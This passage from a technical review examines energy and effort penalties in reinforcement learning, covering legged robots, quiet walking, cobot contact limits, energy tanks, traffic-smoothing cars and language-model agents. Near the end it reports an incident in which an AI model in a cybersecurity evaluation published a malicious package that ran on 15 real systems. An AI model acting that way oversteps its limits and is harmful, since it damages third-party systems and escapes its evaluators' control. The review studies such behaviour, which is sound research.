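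The Weights & Biases sweep for the navigation task varied the discount factor, which controls time pressure, together with the weight of the impact penalty. The impact weight had much more influence on the overall score. Unlike in *SafeLife 1.0*, larger weights tended to reduce side effects, though no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust pattern and spare the fragile one. The result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure on damage, because the researchers were looking for an agent that could find a distant exit and the score combines task reward, episode length and damage.

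Gridworlds also leave out much of what makes effort penalties attractive to engineers. In the worlds described here, a move takes one step whether the agent crosses empty floor or pushes a box, and nothing has mass, speed or momentum. Experiments in them can test a penalty on steps, but not whether a penalty on energy makes a machine move more slowly or hit things less hard.

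## Robot training: what energy penalties do to movement

Experiments with walking robots can show whether an energy penalty makes a robot move more gently. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot with 12 motors, to walk at a set speed while using little energy. A neural network read the robot's joint angles, joint speeds, body tilt and foot contacts 100 times a second and chose a target angle for each joint. The robot learned in simulation without a programmed gait (the order and timing in which the feet touch the ground), and the same controllers then ran on the real robot.

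### Three gaits from one reward

At each time step the robot received

$$r = -20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\tau^\top \dot q + 20\,v^*.$$

Here $v_x$ is the robot's forward speed, $v^*$ the target speed, $v_y$ its sideways speed and $\omega$ its turning rate. The fourth term is the energy penalty, the sum of each joint's torque $\tau$ times its velocity $\dot q$. The last term is a survival bonus, which the robot receives until the episode ends or it falls. Without the bonus, almost every reward would be negative, so the robot could improve its total by falling over at once.

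Fu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of three target speeds, using the same reward weights each time, and got three different gaits. They compared each controller's energy use with that of a model-based controller, which calculates leg forces from a physical model and follows a footfall pattern chosen in advance.

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, model-based | Saving |
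|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot landing at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 | 65% |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal feet landing together | 41.2 | 77.2 | 47% |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, in the air for about half of each cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 | 3% |

These figures come from simulation, where both controllers moved at nearly the same speeds. The model-based controller isn't designed to save energy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The real robot's feet landed in the same order as in simulation, and its average speeds were 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 m/s. Sheep and horses change gait in the same sequence, and the robot's speeds were close to those of sheep relative to leg length.

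Saving energy doesn't always produce gentle movement. At 1.5 m/s the economical gait is a bounce, in which the whole robot leaves the ground and lands on all four feet at about the same time. Fu and colleagues tested the walk and the trot with two water bottles strapped to the robot's back, but not the bounce, because the extra kilogram would have stopped the operator from quickly lifting the robot if something went wrong.

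### Useful by-products

Robot designers often add separate penalties for torque, sudden changes in torque, slipping feet, fast joints and large actions. Fu and colleagues included none of these penalties in their reward, yet all five quantities fell during training as energy use fell. This is physically plausible because a robot can save energy by reducing either torque or joint velocity, and a sliding foot loses energy to friction.

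The falling curves are weaker evidence than they look, because an untrained robot flails and learning to walk would reduce some of these quantities anyway. In SafeLife, side effects also fell early in training while agents learned the task. A better test is to remove the energy term and train again. When Fu and colleagues did this, all the resulting controllers tapped their feet rapidly, and one simulated robot fell off the terrain after 4 seconds. Such fast tapping can burn out the motors, so these controllers were unusable on the real robot.

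In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the energy term more thoroughly. They trained controllers for the Unitree Go2, a similar robot, on simulated stairs, slopes and rough ground, with 12 training runs for each version. The two versions compared here differed only in the energy penalty. Both had the same map of the ground and the same limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, abrupt actions and body tilt. Cost of transport is energy use divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance travelled. A higher terrain level means harder ground.

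| Measure | No energy penalty | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport on flat ground | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| Terrain level reached | 3.72 | 3.11 |
| Time with no foot on the ground | 22–26% | 0% |
| Speed error | 0.17 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Speed error with a 20 ms control delay | 0.47 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Real robot, two platforms and a steep ramp down | 0 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| Real robot, ramp up and a platform | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |

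The robot trotted when trained with the energy penalty and bounded when trained without it. Bounding produced 250% higher vertical body acceleration than trotting, 65% higher joint acceleration and a 35% higher 95th percentile of vertical ground force. The bounding robot climbed more difficult terrain in simulation but did worse on the real obstacles. Kordos and colleagues think it did worse on them because it spent a quarter of its time in the air, which left little margin for errors in timing.

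Two other groups found that controllers trained with no energy penalty moved too violently to use. One controller took large jumps on a real Go2 robot and could not finish a 12-foot walk. The others ran fast in simulation, but the researchers judged them unsafe to try on hardware. Across these studies, an energy penalty reliably removes the wasteful, violent motion that reinforcement learning otherwise tends to produce.

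The by-products are less reliable when the energy penalty has to replace other safeguards. Kordos and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the limits on torque, joint speed and other quantities. The worst violation rate for any one limit on any one joint was 53.4% of time steps, compared with 0.5% when the limits were in force. The robot also used more energy per metre than one trained with limits and no energy penalty, with a cost of transport of 1.53 against 1.18. It had learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator, with movements that a real robot could not safely make. Turning the limits into ordinary reward penalties lowered the violation rate to 1.9%, but the worst torques still exceeded the 20 N m limit by 37.8 N m.

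This seems to contradict Fu and colleagues, whose robot kept its torques low without being explicitly trained to. One possible reason is that their setup limited the robot in less obvious ways. Each joint's target could move only 0.15 or 0.4 radians from the standing position, and an episode ended if the body tilted too far or sank too low. Their ground was also gentler for the three gaits.

### Which energy?

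"Energy penalty" covers several formulas, which reward different movements. Fu and colleagues used net mechanical power, in which a joint that is braking offsets one that is pushing. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, used absolute values instead, because a braking motor doesn't recharge the battery. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, penalised the sum of absolute torques, reasoning that a motor draws current even when the joint isn't moving. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, fitted a formula to a real robot's battery use, with terms for mechanical work and motor heat and a constant 42 for the electronics.

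The torque version produced strange gaits when Peri and colleagues combined it with conventional rewards for walking style. One robot raised its body as high as it could, which reduced the torque at each step but left its legs little room to move, so it took short, rapid steps. Another walked on two legs and dragged the other two. A third hopped. All of these gaits save torque, but dragging two feet across a room is not low-impact. For the controllers they ran on a real robot, Peri and colleagues added a reward for resembling the manufacturer's gait.

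### Standing still, flat ground and one controller for every speed

The robot that Fu and colleagues trained learned to stand still after about 500 of its 15,000 training iterations, and only later began to walk. Under the reward formula, a robot that stands still scores about zero, because it loses $20v^*$ for missing the target speed, gains $20v^*$ as its survival bonus and uses almost no energy. A robot that flails about early in training scores less than that. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, where any small change lowers the score, although walking well scores far more.

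Whether an energy penalty makes standing still the better option depends on its weight. If a gait uses $E$ units of energy per metre, a robot that moves at exactly the target speed $v^*$ scores $(20 - 0.04E)\,v^*$. With the measured energy figures, the penalty removes about 6% of the reward for walking and 18% of the reward for bouncing. The weight would have to be about 16 times larger for standing still to score as well as walking, and 5.5 times larger for it to score as well as bouncing. In this experiment, the penalty was therefore strong enough to favour one gait over another but far too weak to discourage movement altogether. Kordos and colleagues raised their penalty gradually over the first 12,000 iterations, which gives a robot time to learn to walk before the penalty reaches full strength.

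The three natural-looking gaits needed slightly bumpy ground as well as the energy penalty. When Fu and colleagues trained the robot on perfectly flat ground, all 10 runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. Bumps force a robot to lift its feet and recover from stumbles, which a low-energy controller doesn't need to do on flat ground.

Training one controller for all speeds also failed at first, because it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds where bouncing would have used less energy. Fu and colleagues solved this by training the three separate controllers first and then training a new one to imitate them. They gradually replaced the imitation with ordinary training over the whole range of speeds.

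Fu and colleagues noted that designers can add penalties for hard ground impacts on rough terrain, because such terrain otherwise damages the robot quickly. These extra penalties did not cause the irregular gaits seen there. But the energy penalty alone didn't protect the robot well enough from its own footfalls, and it wasn't designed to protect what the feet land on.

Later work has disputed whether energy explains the change of gait. *DeepTransition* (2023) argues that the main reason is viability, meaning the avoidance of falls. On flat ground, switching from a walk to a trot improved both viability and energy efficiency, but on ground with gaps it improved only viability. Kordos and colleagues trained a robot with a strong energy penalty, and it trotted at every speed. They suggest that this may be because they penalised energy per second rather than per metre.

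### Setting the penalty weight

The difference between energy per second and energy per metre matters because power rises steeply with speed. Taking the figures of Fu and colleagues as joules, their robot used about 11 watts at a walk, 40 at a trot and 131 at a bounce. A weight that suits the walk therefore subtracts twelve times as much from the bounce, and a single controller for all speeds has to cope with both. Liang and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for low energy per unit of movement:

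$$R_{en} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i |\tau_i|\,|\dot q_i|}{1000\,|v_x| + 500\,|\omega_z|}\right).$$

The exponential keeps the energy bonus between 0 and 1, the same range as the reward for matching the commanded speed. One training run produced a single controller for the Unitree Go1 that changed gait by itself. The robot walked with four separate footfalls up to about 0.4 m/s, walked on diagonal pairs up to 1.1 m/s, trotted up to 1.7 m/s, and above that trotted with all four feet briefly off the ground. Without the bonus, it bounced at every speed. With a bonus weight of 1.5, it stopped moving when told to go faster than 1.9 m/s. A weight of 1 worked in every test. The energy bonus was not enough by itself, so the reward also included small penalties for limbs hitting the ground, abrupt actions and a tilted trunk.

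Most designers still choose the weight by trial and error. *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking that treats energy as a constraint, argues that these weights have no clear physical meaning and that designers often set them too low to reduce torque much. Peri and colleagues show that a weight can transfer poorly between tasks. A simulated dog ran well with a weight of 0.01 but crawled with 0.1, yet 0.1 worked for the same dog walking and for a humanoid sitting down. Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, attribute this sensitivity to controllers having to learn gait, balance and energy economy at once. They train a fast controller for the joints and a separate, slower one that adjusts the gait to save energy.

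Peri and colleagues remove the weight by changing how the network learns. Training works out two gradients, $g_R$ for the task and $g_E$ for energy, which show how each objective responds to small changes in the network. The method keeps only the part of the energy gradient that is at right angles to the task gradient:

$$g_E - \frac{g_R \cdot g_E}{g_R \cdot g_R}\, g_R.$$

Suppose a network has two adjustable numbers, the task gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the energy gradient is $(-3, 4)$. Following the full energy gradient would push the first number the wrong way for the task. The projection removes that part and leaves $(0, 4)$, which changes only the second number. The method then shrinks this to $(0, 1)$ so that its length doesn't exceed that of the task gradient. If the steps are small, each update saves energy without affecting the task.

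On ten simulated tasks, this method used 64% less torque on average than training without an energy penalty, with similar task performance. On a real Go2 robot walking at 0.5 m/s, it drew 19.74% less current and applied 15.8% less torque than a controller with a hand-tuned penalty. When the robot stood still, the two controllers were about equal. Outdoors, over two trials on each surface, the method drew about 24.5% less current on concrete and 7.7% less on grass.

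The details of the projection matter. Peri and colleagues also tried an older version, which removes the conflicting part of the energy gradient only when the two gradients point in opposing directions, and doesn't limit the energy gradient's size. On all four humanoid tasks, the simulated robot saved energy by falling over with its motors hardly working. As with the toppling robot in section 2, the lowest-effort behaviour involved a heavy machine hitting the floor.

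The EIPO method, which Mahankali and colleagues adapted to walking robots, uses two controllers. One learns only to do the task, and the other learns to do it equally well with as little energy as possible. The method gives the task more weight when the second controller falls behind the first, and gives saving energy more weight when the second catches up.

Mahankali and colleagues trained a simulated Go1 to run as fast as it could. Its peak speed was 2.12 m/s with no energy penalty, between 1.37 and 1.64 m/s with each of eight fixed penalty weights, and 2.86 m/s with EIPO. On the real robot, the EIPO controller reached about 2.5 m/s and was still accelerating, while one with a fixed penalty reached about 1.5 m/s.

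EIPO is clearly better for an engineer who wants a fast robot, but worse for anyone hoping that an energy penalty will limit the harm a robot can do. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the fixed penalties cut the energy of a collision at top speed by 40 to 58%, while EIPO raised it by about 80%. The fixed penalties restrained the robot by making it worse at its task, which methods like EIPO and gradient projection are designed to prevent. If designers adopt these methods, energy penalties will still remove wasted movement but will no longer slow robots down.

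### Three meanings of "predictable"

People may call a robot predictable because it moves smoothly, because an observer can anticipate what it will do, or because its behaviour depends on little information. A robot can move smoothly and still be hard to anticipate, for example if it drifts gently around a room at random, and a jerky machine such as a pile driver can be easy to anticipate.

There is good evidence that energy penalties make motion smoother. Fu and colleagues saw tapping appear when they removed the energy term, and Kordos and colleagues measured lower joint and body accelerations with an energy penalty in a comparison where nothing else differed. Smooth motion was also more robust, since the trotting robot tolerated the control delay that made the bounding one tip over.

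Liang and colleagues came closest to testing whether an energy term makes a robot easier to anticipate. They told a simulated robot to walk at 1 m/s while turning at 0.5 radians per second, which should trace a circle with a radius of 2 m, and gave it no feedback about its position. The robot trained with the energy term stayed closer to the circle, and its error built up much more slowly. They explain that the term removes movements unrelated to the command. Someone who knew the command could therefore predict the robot's position better, but a bystander usually has to work out the robot's goal from its movement.

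Roboticists call motion that reveals its goal early "legible", and an energy penalty can discourage it. Suppose a robot starts 4 m from a wall, opposite the midpoint between two doors that are 1 m apart. The straight path to the right-hand door is 4.03 m long, and halfway there the robot is only 25 cm off the midline, so a person waiting by the doors can't easily tell which one it will use. If it first moves 50 cm to the right and then straight ahead, the path is 4.5 m long, but the goal is clear almost from the start. At 30 J per metre the clearer route uses 14 J more, so an energy penalty favours the ambiguous one. None of the robot studies in this section asked people to guess where the robot was going.

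Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) penalise unpredictability directly in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*. They measure it with the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next state given the present one. If a robot at a junction turns left or right with equal probability, its entropy there is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If it turns left 95% of the time, the entropy is about 0.20, and if it always turns left, it is zero. Their agents maximise the task reward minus the entropy rate multiplied by a weight $k$. The researchers estimate the uncertainty from a learned environment model's errors in predicting each next state.

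In simulated highway driving, an entropy penalty with a weight of $k = 1$ lowered the entropy rate from −0.88 to −1.51 compared with ordinary PPO training (the measure can be negative when states are continuous). The cars' average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.05, they stopped overtaking, and their episodes lasted longer. At a roundabout, the same penalty made cars keep a constant high speed to get through as quickly as possible, because most of the uncertainty came from the roundabout. Simulated walking robots trained with the penalty followed narrower, more repetitive paths. The entropy penalty caused all these changes, and none of the experiments tested an energy penalty for the same purpose.

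Jarne Ornia and colleagues trace the third meaning, behaviour that uses little information, to work by Eysenbach and others in 2021. That work penalised agents for the number of bits of information they used, which led to simpler behaviour. Results from Kordos and colleagues suggest that saving energy can instead make a robot's behaviour more complex. Their robot without an energy penalty lifted its feet high everywhere. The one with the penalty lifted them 2.28 cm on flat ground and 5.72 cm on uneven ground. Its diagonal feet were on the ground together 81% of the time on flat ground and 56% on uneven ground. To save energy it had to use more information about the terrain, so an observer who can't see the ground would find its steps harder to predict.

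Energy penalties may make training results more consistent, which matters more to the developer than to a bystander. When Kordos and colleagues tested a range of weights for the energy penalty, results varied less between training runs at higher weights.

### What happens to the floor

The studies in this section record the robot's speed, torque, energy use, gait and falls. The ground force that Kordos and colleagues measured is the closest they come to measuring an effect on something other than the robot. In a real-world test, Fu and colleagues sent their robot across loose planks, and one shifted under its front foot. They reported that the robot stayed upright and crossed. The test was meant to check this, not where the planks ended up.

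Some of these training setups discourage contact, but mainly to protect the robot. Mahankali and colleagues ended an episode when any part of the robot except a foot touched something, to discourage behaviour that could damage the robot, but they did not restrict what the feet could land on.

An energy penalty could make a robot more likely to kick small objects on the floor. A robot that lifts its feet 2.28 cm will kick a 3 cm book that a higher-stepping robot would clear, unless it detects the book in time. The Go2 in the experiments by Kordos and colleagues used a map of the ground ahead to lift its feet when needed. But the map contained only heights on an 8 cm grid, so it could miss a phone charger and couldn't distinguish a closed laptop from a paving slab of the same thickness.

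## Machines among people: noise, collisions and traffic

Researchers pay more attention to a machine's effect on its surroundings when it works near people, because owners complain about noise, employers have to prevent injuries, and drivers share the road. Some studies measured the effect on other people, so readers can check whether the benefit came from saving energy or from a separate term in the objective.

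### Quiet footsteps

One of the main complaints from owners of aibo, Sony's robot dog, is the sound of its footsteps. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that makes it walk more quietly. Sound is hard to simulate, so they penalised the speed of each foot as it met the ground. Some of a foot's kinetic energy becomes sound when it lands.

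The robot first learned to walk with light penalties on noisy movement. Once it followed speed commands well enough, the researchers raised the penalty on foot contact speed fivefold and doubled the penalties on joint acceleration and on abrupt tilting of the body. The penalty on squared torque kept the same weight in both phases, so a heavier effort penalty does not explain the quieter walk. The controller could also soften each leg just before the foot landed and stiffen it again to carry the body.

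A microphone in the robot's head, about 10 cm from the feet, recorded the robot walking with the new controller, with a conventional reinforcement-learning controller, and in Sony's normal and quiet walking modes. The new controller was the quietest across the speeds tested, though Watanabe and colleagues present the sound levels only as a graph. In simulation, the robot's feet hit the ground at an average of 0.123 m/s with the new controller and 0.417 m/s with the conventional one, which means about 91% less kinetic energy per landing with the new controller.

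An energy penalty would give a robot almost no reason to make this improvement. If a foot has a mass of 0.2 kg and the robot takes ten steps per metre, landing at the lower speed saves about 0.16 J per metre. That is half a percent of the total for a robot that uses 30 J per metre, and the motors may use more than that to slow the foot. Watanabe and colleagues likewise note that earlier energy-efficient gaits were not quieter, though they cite another group's robot and did not test a heavier torque penalty. An energy penalty probably does quieten a robot that would otherwise bound, since Kordos and colleagues measured lower peak ground forces with one. Any further quietening needs its own penalty, like those Fu and colleagues used for hard footfalls on rough ground.

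Penalising noise has the familiar drawback of discouraging movement, since a robot makes little noise when it stands still. When the researchers applied the full penalties from the start, aibo did not learn to walk. The quietest controller was also the worst at climbing slopes, while the loudest climbed the steepest one, at 7 degrees.

*Minimizing Acoustic Noise* (Cao, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports measured sound levels for the larger Unitree Go1. Its controller takes a setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The reward includes a penalty on how fast each foot drops when $\beta$ is 1, but not when it is 0. The penalty on joint power has the same weight at every setting. The table gives averages over wood, carpet and tiles, with the robot told to walk at 0.5 m/s. The sensor was on the robot's body, and the cooling fan alone produced about 55 dBA (decibels adjusted for human hearing).

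| Controller | Mean noise (dBA) | Peak noise (dBA) |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree's built-in controller | 79.0 | 82.8 |
| DreamWaQ, a learned controller for rough ground | 72.6 | 81.6 |
| Quiet controller, $\beta = 0$ | 68.9 | 76.5 |
| Quiet controller, $\beta = 1$ | 64.8 | 73.0 |

Switching on the footfall term, with the joint-power penalty unchanged, lowered the mean noise by 4.1 dBA. The setting also cuts the reward for keeping to the commanded speed by 20%, so part of the difference could come from slower walking. But Cao and colleagues compared the controllers at equal actual speeds on a wooden floor, and the $\beta = 1$ controller was still the quietest.

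Even without the footfall term, the controller was 3.7 dBA quieter than DreamWaQ. The penalties on joint power and jerky movement may have helped, but the controllers also differ in other ways. Cao and colleagues measured the largest reduction on carpet, 9.4 dBA below DreamWaQ, compared with 7.7 on wood and 6.2 on tiles, although they write that the largest reductions came on wood and tiles.

### From contact energy to a speed limit

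A robot arm that shares a workbench with people needs a limit on how hard it can hit them. One approach, called power and force limiting, permits contact but keeps force and pressure below set values. The specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, covers this approach. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, ISO 10218-2:2025, part of the main standard for industrial robots, now incorporates its content. *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide, reports that the limits did not change in 2025 but that testing against them became mandatory.

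A force limit becomes a speed limit in two steps. If the body behaves like a spring with stiffness $k$, pressing on it until it pushes back with force $F$ takes energy

$$E = \frac{F^2}{2k}.$$

Suppose the limit is 150 N and the stiffness is 30 N per millimetre. The allowed energy is then 0.375 J. In the worst case all the arm's kinetic energy goes into the body, so $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ and the highest allowed speed is

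$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}}.$$

An arm with a moving mass of 6 kg may travel at up to 0.35 m/s. If it picks up a load that raises the moving mass to 24 kg, the limit falls to 0.18 m/s. These numbers are illustrative, and real limits depend on which part of the body the arm could hit.

The calculation so far assumes that the person doesn't move. A hand that is free to move recoils and absorbs less energy. For a 0.6 kg hand and the same allowed energy, the mass in the formula becomes $6 \times 0.6 / 6.6 = 0.55$ kg, and the arm can travel at up to 1.2 m/s. A hand against a table can't recoil, and the motors may keep pushing after the arm has lost its speed, so force needs a limit as well as contact energy. Pressure needs one too, because 150 N from a padded surface is much less dangerous than 150 N from a sharp edge.

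The standard puts into practice the argument in section 2 about harm per joule. It does not require one constant for every object in a room, because it covers only human bodies, and engineers can measure how much force a body tolerates.

A penalty on the arm's total energy use could give the opposite result. Suppose the arm has to move 1 m, draws 48 W the whole time to run its electronics and hold itself up, and loses its kinetic energy when it stops. The total energy in joules is

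$$\frac{48}{v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6 \cdot v^2,$$

which is lowest at 2 m/s. Moving at that speed uses 36 J, while moving at the safe speed of 0.35 m/s uses about 136 J. An arm that minimises total energy therefore travels at 2 m/s and carries 12 J into anyone in its way, 32 times the allowed amount. Raising the penalty weight doesn't slow it down, because the slow movement is the one that uses more energy.

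### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a running allowance of energy that a controller can use to move a robot. The designer fills the tank at the start, each movement drains it, and when it is empty the controller can no longer drive the robot. Engineers use tanks to make a system passive, meaning it cannot give out more energy than it has stored.

In *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025), a tank sits between a learned policy and the robot. At each time step the system calculates the power $p_t$ that the policy's command would use and multiplies the command by a factor $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1, with

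$$\gamma_t \le \min\left(\frac{P_{\max}}{p_t},\ \frac{E_t}{p_t\,\Delta t}\right).$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the highest allowed power, $E_t$ is the energy left in the tank, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The full formula also prevents division by zero. Suppose the tank holds 2 J, the power limit is 5 W, each step lasts 0.01 seconds, and the policy keeps issuing commands that would use 20 W. The system scales every command to a quarter, the tank loses 0.05 J per step, and after 0.4 seconds the robot receives no more power. These limits apply whatever the policy has learned, so even a badly trained policy cannot exceed them.

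Another option is to train the policy to stay within the energy allowance. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) adds two training constraints, one on the remaining energy budget and one on the rate of energy flow, so that the policy uses energy sparingly and seldom reaches the tank's limit. Because the system's learned predictions of constraint violations can be wrong, the paper recommends keeping the tank in place when the robot runs.

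An energy tank doesn't make a robot safe by itself, and *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) warns against equating passivity with safety. If all 2 J in the example went into moving a 6 kg arm, the arm would reach 0.82 m/s and hit a person with about five times the energy the contact limit allows. The paper also notes that tasks such as walking need a continuous supply of energy. Refilling the tank lets the robot walk, but the total then no longer limits the energy of a single collision.

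### A hundred cars on a highway

In dense traffic, a driver who brakes lightly makes the next driver brake a little harder, and so on until a car far behind has to stop. These stop-and-go waves waste fuel because the cars keep slowing down and speeding up. An automated car can weaken a wave by leaving a larger gap and using it to slow down gently. The CIRCLES project tested this in November 2022 with 100 Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the controllers and how the reward changed during development.

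| Version | Fuel counted in the reward | Other changes | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own car | None | Cars crashed to avoid further penalties and left very large gaps |
| 2 | Own car | Bonus per time step, penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes and large gaps continued; most controllers worsened fuel economy |
| 3 | Own car and the 24 behind it | Longer planning horizon, past speeds of the car ahead | No crashes; fuel economy up 20% overall and 27% for the automated car |
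| 4 | Same as version 3 | Small penalty on the gap, target speed from a central server | Up 23% overall and 27% for the automated car |
| 5 (used on the road) | Same as version 3 | Controls the speed and gap settings of the car's cruise control | Up 23% overall |

Every version also penalised the car's own acceleration. In version 2, even the controllers that saved fuel for their own car saved none for the traffic as a whole. Suppose a manoeuvre saves the automated car 10 ml of fuel but makes each of the 24 cars behind it burn 1 ml more. The group burns 14 ml more in total, yet a reward that counts only the automated car's fuel still favours the manoeuvre. Counting the other cars' fuel as well would make the reward discourage it.

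The change from version 2 to version 3 does not clearly support this explanation, though, because the planning horizon and the inputs also changed. A controller that plans further ahead might have stopped crashing even if the reward still counted only its own fuel.

Version 5 maximises

$$1 - c_1 a^2 - c_2 (v - v_{sp})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i - c_4 P,$$

where $a$ is the car's acceleration, $v$ its speed, $v_{sp}$ the target speed, and $E_i$ the fuel use of car $i$ among the $n$ cars counted. $P$ is 1 if the gap is outside its limits and 0 otherwise. The fuel term by itself has a bad solution, which Jang and colleagues point out. The way to use the least fuel is to stop, and a stopped car also saves the fuel of everyone stuck behind it.

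A set of 276 cameras recorded traffic along about 4 miles of the highway, and a model estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its type, speed, acceleration and the slope of the road. Jang and colleagues found that, during the morning rush on the three days when the learned controllers ran, vehicles closer behind an active test car used less fuel on average and their speeds varied less. They also measured the spread of speed and acceleration in slower traffic during one hour on the last day. It was 10.23 for vehicles within 300 m behind a test car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 m behind, so about 29% lower for the closer group.

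These results suggest that the cars smoothed the traffic, but Jang and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They could not know how the same traffic would have behaved without the test cars. Conditions changed too much from day to day for a simple comparison, and the one day without any automated cars had bad weather. Vehicles near a test car also drove more slowly on average, and a slower car uses less fuel per second even if its fuel use per mile stays the same. A car that gets 35 miles per gallon burns 1.14 gallons an hour at 40 mph and 1.03 at 36 mph, about 10% less, but uses the same amount of fuel for the journey. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the team's blog post, gives energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars, but that figure is also uncertain without a comparison to the same traffic with no test cars.

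### Saving fuel at other drivers' expense

In the same project, saving fuel sometimes slowed other drivers. In simulated free-flowing traffic, a controller designed for low speeds cut fuel use per mile by about 25% but lowered the average speed from 71.9 to 52.1 mph, so a 10-mile trip took 11.5 minutes instead of 8.3. In simulated stop-and-go traffic, it saved 18 to 23% of the fuel and lowered speeds by only about 2%. At a simulated bottleneck, it saved 7 to 8% and traffic moved about 8% faster. Because the fuel term did not prevent the delay to other drivers in free-flowing traffic, the team used this controller only below 60 mph. Above that speed, another controller took over, which kept up with free-flowing traffic but saved no fuel in it.

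Human drivers who save fuel can also take up more of the road. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025) tested drivers on a closed circuit before and after a course in smooth driving. After the course, they used less fuel, as calculated from their movements, with no significant change in average speed. But they left larger and more variable gaps, so the group occupied more road. If the road space per car rises from 25 to 30 m at 50 km/h, the number of cars that can pass in an hour falls from 2,000 to about 1,670, and in a busy lane the rest have to wait. Another test in the same study found the opposite effect on spacing, so the result may depend on the setting. Larger gaps also let a car absorb stop-and-go waves, so their overall effect depends on whether the road has such waves or a queue of cars waiting to get on.

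Energy use can also rise when other people benefit. In the simulations of *A Nested Graph Reinforcement Learning-based Decision-making Strategy for Eco-platooning* (2024), raising the share of automated cars from 10% to 20% let more traffic through but slightly increased the platoon's energy use. A designer who looked only at energy would have judged the result to be worse.

### Caps and penalties

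In the successful cases, the useful quantity was often energy that affected other people. Foot speed determines the energy of a footfall, the contact limit covers the energy that reaches a person's body, and the highway reward counts fuel that other drivers burn. The machine's total energy use was a poor guide to all of these. The studies of quiet walking show that a separate footfall term works, but they do not show that an energy penalty could never help, because none of them tried a much heavier one without a footfall term.

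A cap on contact energy also differs from a penalty on the same energy, because a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty. In section 2, the best speed for a robot with an energy penalty and a time penalty satisfied $v^3 = cd/(wm)$. If a factory becomes busier and its managers raise the time penalty $c$ eightfold, the best speed doubles and the energy of a collision quadruples. Under a cap of 0.375 J, the 6 kg arm still travels at no more than 0.35 m/s, however valuable its work becomes. The designer also doesn't have to choose a penalty weight for the cap, but does have to know how much contact a person can tolerate, which doesn't depend on the task.

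However, a cap does not reward the machine for staying far below it. The third highway controller followed the car ahead at the largest gap the limits allowed, and the team added a penalty on the gap to make it follow more closely. Similarly, an arm that never exceeds 0.35 m/s could bump into the same worker many times a day. A designer who wants fewer and gentler contacts needs both the cap and a penalty on contact.

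A cap also covers only the harms that someone thought to limit. ISO (2025) recognises that noise can be a significant hazard but excludes it from ISO 10218-2, so an arm can satisfy every contact limit and still be too loud to work beside.

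## Language-model agents with limited effort

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions on a computer. The model reads a request, writes out its reasoning and calls a tool, such as one that runs a command, edits a file or clicks a button. The program passes the result back to the model, which chooses the next action. Each pass through this loop is called a turn. The agent has no motors, so designers measure its effort in tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word), tool calls, elapsed time or money.

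The energy a software action uses is almost no guide to its consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which one of the company's models published a malicious software package, believing the internet was simulated. The upload took almost no energy, but the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

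Tool calls have a similar weakness, because an agent can write a script that changes a thousand files and run it with one call.

### Charges, caps and settings

During training, a designer can subtract a charge for each unit of effort from the task reward $R$:

$$R - c_1 N_{\text{tokens}} - c_2 N_{\text{calls}} - c_3 T - c_4 M.$$

Here $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $N_{\text{calls}}$ the number of tool calls, $T$ the elapsed time and $M$ the money spent. The weights $c_1$ to $c_4$ set how much each quantity counts, and most designers would set some of them to zero.

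These quantities can move in opposite directions. The model usually rereads the whole record of its work at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record, an agent reads 110,000 tokens over 10 turns and 420,000 over 20, so doubling the turns nearly quadruples the reading. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which compared eight models on four benchmarks, found that switching off reasoning did not reliably save money, because the agents compensated with longer runs and therefore more rereading. A penalty on reasoning tokens alone could therefore lead an agent to take more actions.

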